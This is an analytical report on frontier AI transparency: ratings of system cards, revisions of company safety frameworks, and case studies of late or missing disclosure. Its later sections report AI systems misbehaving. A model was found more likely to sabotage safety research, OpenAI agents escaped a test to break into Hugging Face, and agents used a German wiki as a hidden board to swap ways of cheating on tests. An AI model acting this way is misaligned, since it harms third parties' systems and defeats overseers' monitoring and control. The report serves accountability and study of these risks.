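xAI came last in the Stanford index and close to the top in another rating. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, built an automated system that searches for public documents about a model and has three language models vote on whether each topic is covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. They scored 50 models for less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic got about 80%.

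Both ratings may still be right. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, and xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on such subjects, including refusals and dangerous uses. The Stanford researchers scored an earlier model, Grok 3, and spread their points over many subjects on which xAI publishes little. They are also stricter about evidence, since for some points a company must release the code and prompts needed to repeat its tests.

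Automated scores also need some human checking. When Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent, it found much that they had missed, but it also returned material that only looked relevant, and it took an expert to tell the difference. The Atlas may be more useful for showing where documentation is missing than for its ranking. Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 of the 200 points available for documenting deceptive behaviour and 116 of the 200 available for tests of child safety.

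A third rating ranks companies in yet another order, so a developer that wanted to look transparent could probably cite a rating in which it does well. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine companies on how well they disclose changes to a model after its release, which matters because a system card describes the model as it was at release. OpenAI came first with 23 points and Meta last with 8, and the average was 44% of the maximum.

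### STREAM and the quality of reporting

With a checklist of topics, a company gets credit for mentioning a test even if readers can't tell what the result means. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out a much more detailed standard for a narrower subject, the benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that developers use to find out whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The team consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

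STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- how the test relates to a specific threat;
- how its makers wrote and marked it;
- how the testers drew out the model's full ability, known as elicitation;
- how well the model did, and how uncertain that result is;
- how well people did on the same test;
- how the developer interpreted the results.

A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. On one criterion, for example, a report earns half a point if the developer states whether a test score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. To earn the full point, the developer must also give the scores that would count, justify them and state whether it chose them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample answer that is specific enough to be proved wrong. In it, a score below 60%, the level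 of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems, and anything higher calls for more testing.

Two of the scoring rules are unusual. The information must appear in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for facts that appear only in someone else's paper. A developer also loses no credit for withholding a sensitive detail if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about it. Most ratings either penalise a redaction or accept the developer's account of it without checking.

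STREAM measures only the reporting. A developer could earn full marks by clearly describing a badly designed test, or a model that nobody should release, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe. The other ratings also measure only reporting. Raters can establish that a fact is missing, that a statement is vague or that a company used to disclose more, but finding out whether the company is careful would require examining its models and conduct.

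In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 STREAM criteria that applied to one of its tests, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Yet for 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues compared across the reports, at least one company met the criterion at least partly, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. None of them gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete description of the evidence that would have changed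 its conclusion.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with human experts, so readers saw a moderate improvement. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The comparison favours the model on one test, because the experts took a harder version, but it still gives a very different impression of what the model could do.

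These results describe three of the most detailed reports available in early 2025. Some companies had published no report on their flagship model, or had written too little about these dangers to be scored. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so reports from 2026 might well score higher.

### Tracing one claim

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 is old by the standards of the field, but readers can follow one of its claims further than usual because outsiders later ran one of its tests in a different way. OpenAI concluded that o3 had not reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk in its safety framework, but warned that its models were close.

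One piece of evidence was the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote to measure how well a model can work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which each question has a single correct answer, and reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. This suggests that o3 was no more dangerous in this respect.

SecureBio later published its recommended method, a much harder one in which the model must pick out every correct answer to a question. When SecureBio tested both models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its limit and could no longer show improvement.

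| Step | What OpenAI reported | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | An early, single-answer version of the virology test | The format, which OpenAI stated. OpenAI did not explain how it might affect the scores. |
| Running the test | Some information about the conditions | Very little. Without full details of elicitation, nobody could repeat the test exactly or judge whether it drew out the model's full ability. |
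| Result | 59% for both models, with no margin of error | Partly. SecureBio could test the same models, but it used a different method and a slightly different set of questions. |
| Conclusion | Below the "High" threshold | Almost nothing. OpenAI did not state which results, taken together, would have put the model above the threshold. |

The later result does not prove that OpenAI's conclusion was wrong, because OpenAI drew on several tests and a model can improve at virology without crossing the threshold. There is also no sign of bad faith, since SecureBio recommended the harder format only after the card came out. OpenAI changed the format of another biology test in the same card to make the questions harder, and it clearly explained the change.

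But those two identical scores would have misled a careful reader of the card, who could not have discovered the mistake without SecureBio's help. Even SecureBio could not have checked the last step. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally before it tests a model. If OpenAI had published them, readers could have compared the results with a standard it chose in advance.

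### From a score to a judgement

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most important claims usually have the least evidence that others can check. They contrast statements of fact, such as "the model scored 80% on this test", with judgements, such as "the model poses low risk to critical infrastructure". Companies and governments act on the judgements. Checking one requires knowing what the tests covered, how the testers scored them and whether the testers were qualified, and developers seldom publish all of that.

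This is a position paper for a machine-learning conference, and it gives examples of the pattern but does not count how many cards fit it. Its best example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for the model, and two outside organisations published their own evaluations. But Anthropic redacted important parts of the risk assessment and relied heavily on internal methods, so other researchers could not reproduce the results behind its safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this case because they think no developer currently cooperates more.

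*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the model's settings. Where the paper could pair a developer's report with an outsider's, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these details and developers had supplied none.

Only about 2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from more than one organisation, and in about half of those, the results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Most of these benchmarks measure general ability rather than danger, and some details may have been lost when results were entered into the databases that Reuel and colleagues used. Still, when the only score comes from the developer, readers have good reason to wonder whether another organisation would have found the same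 result.

### A close reading of a 2026 card

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, has published a close reading of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, summarised in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

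Simula's most serious complaint is that Anthropic reported safety problems quietly, under a reassuring headline. The card includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to sabotage safety research tasks. The card also reports weaker protection against hidden malicious instructions and weaker handling of conversations about self-harm.

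That is milder than selective disclosure, because the unfavourable facts are there for anyone who reads far enough. It could still mislead a journalist or customer who reads only the summary. Simula's summary does not give the starting rate, so readers cannot tell how serious the sevenfold increase is. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would be a warning sign, whereas a rise from 10% to 70% would make the model unusable for such work.

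Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's best benchmark results, because those results depend on Anthropic's own testing software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. The cards from OpenAI and Google had similar weaknesses, and OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 described comparable declines in safety. Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training.

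Anthropic had stopped publishing some details that its earlier system cards included. Simula's researchers noticed this by comparing the latest card with the earlier ones. Someone who read only the latest card would not know that anything was missing.

They also noticed that Anthropic had added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. An outsider who checks the card by testing the public model on such a task could get a low score because of the safeguard and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

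## How safety frameworks have been written and revised

The purpose of a safety framework is to let readers compare a model's test results with danger thresholds that the developer published before testing. But the developer also designs the tests, judges the results, and can rewrite the framework at short notice. Anthropic, for example, needs only its board's approval to change its framework, after consulting a trust that appoints some of the directors, and may publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

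### The parts of a framework

A safety framework usually has five parts: a danger threshold, a way to test for it, the safeguards required once it is reached, someone who decides, and exceptions. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Part | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological weapons | The model gives novices "meaningful" help beyond the tools of 2021 | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training |
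| Evaluation | Tests, then "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" | No fixed tests; Anthropic "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" |
| Required safeguard | Measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" |
| Decision-maker | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
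| Exceptions | Weaker safeguards are possible if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | Promises to delay apply only in certain competitive conditions |

It would be hard to prove that either company had broken a promise that uses words like "meaningful", "significantly" or "sufficiently". Anthropic's promise about its filters, which block dangerous questions and answers, is easier to check. Someone with access to the old and new filters could attack both in the same way and compare the results.

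Even a precise numerical threshold can still depend on judgement. A model can reach Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research by doubling the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. To apply the threshold, Anthropic must also estimate how fast progress would have been without much help from AI, and judge whether it is "plausible" that automation caused much of the difference. Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

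Promises about procedure are much easier to check. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, so anyone can tell if one is late. It must also show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees and disclose each redaction. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether it followed the main procedures. The company could pass even if its conclusion about a model's danger was indefensible.

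Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had more rules about the tests themselves, and those rules made it possible to see the shortfalls that Anthropic admitted in October 2024. Besides the late round of tests, Anthropic found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the required sixfold margin between current models and a danger threshold. It replaced the margin with a more general requirement because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. Anthropic may be right about the science, but without a precise figure nobody can find the same shortfall again.

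Who decides matters most when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and a board committee oversees them. Employees may request a summary of the group's recommendation, but the public has no such right under the framework, so outsiders might never learn that the leaders had overruled it. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers are creating similar risks anyway.

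### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers the possibility that another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements, provided that it:

- judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

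Suppose OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and a rival released a similar model whose safeguards scored 20. OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective than its rival. The first condition might not prevent this, because the rival's release would already have made the world more dangerous. The least careful developer can therefore set the minimum level of safeguards for everyone else.

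The duty to announce the change is a strength, since readers would learn when OpenAI had used the exception. But OpenAI also lists the "baseline risk from other deployments" as a factor in its ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, and it does not promise an announcement in those cases. It could therefore take a rival's conduct into account without invoking the exception.

Anthropic's clauses set out when it would delay. They concern models capable enough to cross its threshold for automated research.

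| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
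| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise |

Competition would be most dangerous in the last situation. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases its clauses do not cover, but no outsider could show that it had failed to do so.

The second promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its competitors' safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A rival that discloses little can therefore release Anthropic from a promise to delay without either company breaking a rule.

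### Anthropic's change of policy

According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3, published in February 2026, separated what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

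Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

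Anthropic argues that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that openly changing the policy was more honest. It also says the old policy partly succeeded, because Anthropic built better filters against weapons misuse to meet its own requirements, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

Critics call this moving the goalposts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Future of Life Institute that companies that once promised suitable safety measures before release were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than Anthropic's text justifies, because the company must still publish its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. But the critics are right that Anthropic has given up an unconditional promise,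 and publishing an explanation does not replace it.

An earlier, smaller change is also hard to interpret. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. Previously it had excluded only those working for a state. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, rather than from an employee stealing the model. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the exception just as the requirement was about to take effect.

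### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In the 2025 revision, OpenAI began tracking self-improving AI as a separate danger and stopped tracking persuasion. It argued that persuasion needed solutions across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, agrees that society has to respond to persuasive AI but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critique, finds the new version better organised and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But it says the document is not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

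OpenAI has since applied its highest level, Critical, for the first time. It had promised to "halt further development" of a model at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its forthcoming model Astra. Eleven days later it said it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra met the threshold, meaning that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

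Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest training run on hold. This suggests that a threshold can affect what a company does, although the pause also came soon after another OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, mentions both events. OpenAI continued to run Astra with tools, under new monitoring. An outsider would struggle to tell whether this amounted to a halt, because OpenAI decides what counts as further development and when it has specified adequate safeguards.

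Revisions may make some rules stricter. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). The company said it was working on a framework to codify this requirement.

Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework covers manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment more fully than before. The company has said it will update its approach as it identifies new areas of severe risk, which explains additions like these. That policy does not explain a change described by a reviewer for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), who thinks Google DeepMind has "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions.

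Meta also published a new framework in April 2026. It gives more detail on how disasters might happen and includes provisions on losing control of AI, which Meta treats as a young field that needs continued research. Reviewers for the index found that Meta, too, had retreated from pause commitments. They also criticised the framework for leaving thresholds undisclosed and giving the board no power over deployment. One of Meta's criteria is that a catastrophe must be "net-new", meaning that nobody could currently bring it about in the same way without general-purpose AI. This criterion keeps the framework focused, but it might exclude a model that makes an existing danger much more common. OpenAI's criteria, which drew partly on an earlier Meta framework, include a similar test, but OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost.

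New laws have led some companies to write a second safety framework. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as large-scale harm, a far lower threshold than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Because a company can face a legal penalty for breaching its legally required framework, it has a reason to put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one.

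### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

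| Company | Grade for safety framework | Overall score | Latest framework when graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | 2.66 | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.28 | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | April 2026 |
| Meta | C− | 1.32 | April 2026 |
| xAI | D | 0.65 | August 2025 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | None |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | None |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | None |

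Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. They also complained that thresholds were rarely quantitative, and that no independent party had binding authority over the companies' decisions.

The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Each reviewer could weigh the indicators differently, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the gap between a B− and a C+ reflects broad agreement or one strict reviewer. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true. xAI published a framework but got only a slightly better grade than Z.ai and Alibaba, which had not published one, partly because reviewers credited those two with having dedicated safety teams.

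The publisher's views matter too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers are prominent figures who share its concerns. One indicator measures whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another measures whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt.

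These objections weaken the overall ranking more than they weaken the finding about pauses. Readers can check that finding by comparing the old and new frameworks, and Anthropic openly describes its own change. The verdicts on Google DeepMind and Meta involve more interpretation.

### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. They turned eight commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies scored lowest on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17%, pulled down by the 11 companies that had published nothing on the subject.

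As with other ratings of published documents, a company may have scored low because it did not report what it did, rather than because it behaved badly, so the study cannot establish how many companies broke their promises. Companies could have avoided some of this doubt by promising at the outset to publish specific evidence by a specific date.

### Learning or competition

Companies may have revised their frameworks because experience showed that the early thresholds were badly drawn, or because competition made the promises too expensive to keep. The timing of the changes doesn't show which explanation is right. Companies tend to rewrite a rule when a model is close to triggering it, which is both when they discover the rule's faults and when it starts to cost them money.

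Learning explains many changes to the tests well. Anthropic's account of its ambiguous biology results is detailed and believable, and Reuel and colleagues' finding that different organisations often get different results for the same model suggests that a single test score is an unreliable basis for a pause. Learning explains the decision to drop the promise to pause less well. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed an earlier threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept that approach. Its stated reason for no longer promising to act alone is competition, as it fears that careful developers would fall behind careless ones.

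The direction of the changes also suggests that competition played a part. If the early rules were simply inaccurate, companies would probably have tightened some and loosened others. Anthropic has tightened many of its rules on reporting and oversight, and it added new danger thresholds in 2024 and 2025. But it has mostly loosened the rules that could stop it from training or releasing a model. A defender of these changes could reply that the first rules were deliberately cautious, so companies would naturally relax them as they learned more.

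A company could provide better evidence by publishing how its next few models fare under both the old and new rules. Readers could then see whether the old threshold gave false alarms or would have required an expensive delay. Meeting minutes and drafts from before each revision would also help, although a company might show those only to a regulator or external reviewer. Researchers could also check whether companies loosen their rules soon after a rival's release, and whether companies with a comfortable lead loosen them less often.

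If competition was the main obstacle to promising unconditional pauses, Anthropic should be willing to promise them again once competitors have adopted strong safeguards and proved it. Whether it did so would be the most direct test of that explanation.

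## Cases of late, missing and costly disclosure

Individual cases can establish when a company learned something, when it told the public and who reacted. They can therefore reveal a mechanism, such as a company keeping quiet about one incident while it deals with the fallout from another, but they can't show how often that happens. The best-documented cases are mostly scandals, because an undisputed system card that comes out on time rarely makes the news, and a failure to disclose can be studied only if somebody discovers it. Most of these cases also involve OpenAI, which may reflect how closely people watch the company as much as how it behaves.

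### Two missing documents in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety results weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card. Both companies had promised the White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", as Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* pointed out at the time.

Google said the first version was an experimental release. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it did not need its own card. The promise set no date and did not define "significant", so it is hard to prove that either company broke it.

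During those weeks, people outside Google could not tell whether it had found something alarming, had found nothing or had not looked. This is the uncertainty in Dye's model. Google's documentation was also thin when it arrived, as Reed and colleagues found by scoring it against STREAM.

OpenAI's reason has some merit, because a model weaker than one the company has already tested and documented probably adds little catastrophic risk. But readers had to take OpenAI's word that the model was weaker in the ways that matter, and a model can cause problems without being more capable than its predecessors. Transformer gives the example of an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, a problem OpenAI's own tests had failed to catch.

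### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

By the following year, California's SB 53 required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A watchdog group soon tried to use the law.

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the company's framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* was more cautious, stating that the company was treating the model as High although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold.

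Within five days, the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). For a model at this level, the framework calls for safeguards against misbehavior by the model, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before release.

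OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

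The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. A violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars.

Whoever is right about the wording, OpenAI published its interpretation of the rule on the same day it relied on that interpretation. A reader who had studied the framework in January could not have known that the autonomy condition would decide the matter. OpenAI could easily have avoided this problem by amending the framework a month earlier and releasing the model under the new text.

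The case might also lead developers to conclude that, when in doubt, it is safer not to classify a model as High. OpenAI gave its model that classification as a precaution, without being sure it was warranted, and the classification was the basis of the complaint. If the company had decided that the evidence fell short, the Midas Project would have had to argue about cyber tests it could not see.

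### A warning that drew suspicion

In April 2026, Anthropic warned about the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Critics responded by accusing the company of fear-based marketing, or advertising a product by describing how dangerous it is.

The suspicion is reasonable in principle. A claim that a model is too good at finding security flaws is also a claim that it is better than competitors' models, and nobody can tell from the wording whether the company meant to warn people or promote the model. Ding's model of warnings and rivals avoids this problem by assuming that outsiders can check the evidence. In the real case, outsiders could check only some of it because of Anthropic's redactions.

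Later events made the general warning look more credible. In July, OpenAI's models found and exploited unknown flaws in real companies' systems without anyone telling them to attack those companies. This showed that such abilities existed, though it does not confirm what Anthropic said about its own model three months earlier.

Comparing how a company announces different kinds of bad news is a rough way to judge its motives, because a dangerous ability is also impressive, while a safety failure is only embarrassing. Anthropic prominently announced a dangerous ability in April. According to Simula, Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5 reported declines in safety quietly, under a reassuring headline. A company that cared only about warning people would presumably give both kinds of news the same prominence. But one comparison is weak evidence, and a flaw in the world's software is more urgent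 for outsiders than a flaw in one model.

The charge that a safety warning is just advertising can do harm even if it is false. If readers believe it, developers gain less from issuing honest warnings, and software companies may be slower to fix the flaws that developers report.

### OpenAI and the intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models were working as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks on their own. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

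| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet | One team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff decide that the test need not stop | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, repairs the system and later resumes testing | Its incident leaders, who do not realise what the message board means |
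| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
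| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report that includes the warnings from May and June | The public |

OpenAI told the public within a day of making the connection, which is quick. But one of its teams had first seen agents behaving this way about eight weeks earlier. The most damaging facts, the missed warnings, came out five weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI may have needed that time to find them, since it described its July findings as preliminary.

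The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's post on the same day says they "should have". Only the second wording is an admission of fault, which might matter to a prosecutor.

Hugging Face could not have identified who was responsible on its own. It had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but still did not know whether they came from a commercial model with its protections bypassed or a model that anyone could download. The public learned who was responsible because OpenAI searched its own records and chose to report what it found. Silence would have been risky for OpenAI, though, because Hugging Face had a detailed log and had already gone to the police.

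The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, published on the day of the admission, predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability and disclosure standards, and it did. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, and others told the company to preserve documents. None of this resulted from a duty to report. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the intrusion triggered no disclosure rule in California and that OpenAI itself asked for a stricter one. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

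Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted them to search their records, or they may have already known and found it easier to admit after OpenAI had done so. The second explanation would fit the model by Bertomeu and colleagues, in which the damage from staying silent depends on what readers expect of companies in general, but the dates are consistent with both.

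OpenAI also changed how it detects such behaviour, and a company cannot disclose what it fails to notice. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. It calculates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

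### The wiki incident

During these events, OpenAI already knew, or would soon learn, of another episode. Agents had turned DseWiki, a dormant German site for programmers, into a second message board, where they swapped ways to cheat on their tests. According to a timeline by the software developer Willison, the agents began posting on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned up after them on 2 June. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

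The public first heard of the episode on 4 September, when Reuters published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Outside researchers had found the messages in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agents. Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept quiet while executives handled the Hugging Face fallout. Four people said that attempts to widen the company's own investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged any investigation, and argued that the episode was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report about it.

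OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day in a statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduced in full. The company had historically treated misalignment, when a model pursues something its makers did not intend, as a research question to be covered in system cards and papers. It had considered the wiki incident "similar to the ones we'd shared". It had followed the usual procedure for a security breach in the Hugging Face incident, where other people's security had suffered. It acknowledged that its disclosure practices had to expand and promised a framework within weeks.

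OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki, and the evidence suggests two different dates. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the researchers noticed the agents stopped after visits to the site from addresses tied to OpenAI. If those visitors understood what they were seeing, some employees knew in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. The Reuters sources said officials learned of the wiki only "weeks" before September.

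The date affects how to read an update that OpenAI (2026) had added to its first announcement on 28 July. OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion. It also listed the kinds of public website its models had used, such as sites for pasting code, but did not mention a wiki. If the people who wrote the update knew about DseWiki, this is a clear case of selective disclosure, even though every sentence in it could be true, but if they did not know, it is an honest report of an unfinished search.

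OpenAI's distinction between a security breach and a research finding has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for serious security breaches and serious harm, and that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits neither. But the label had practical effects, because one of the first steps in a security breach is to tell the victim. The wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, and its host, who also hosts five other affected sites, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch.

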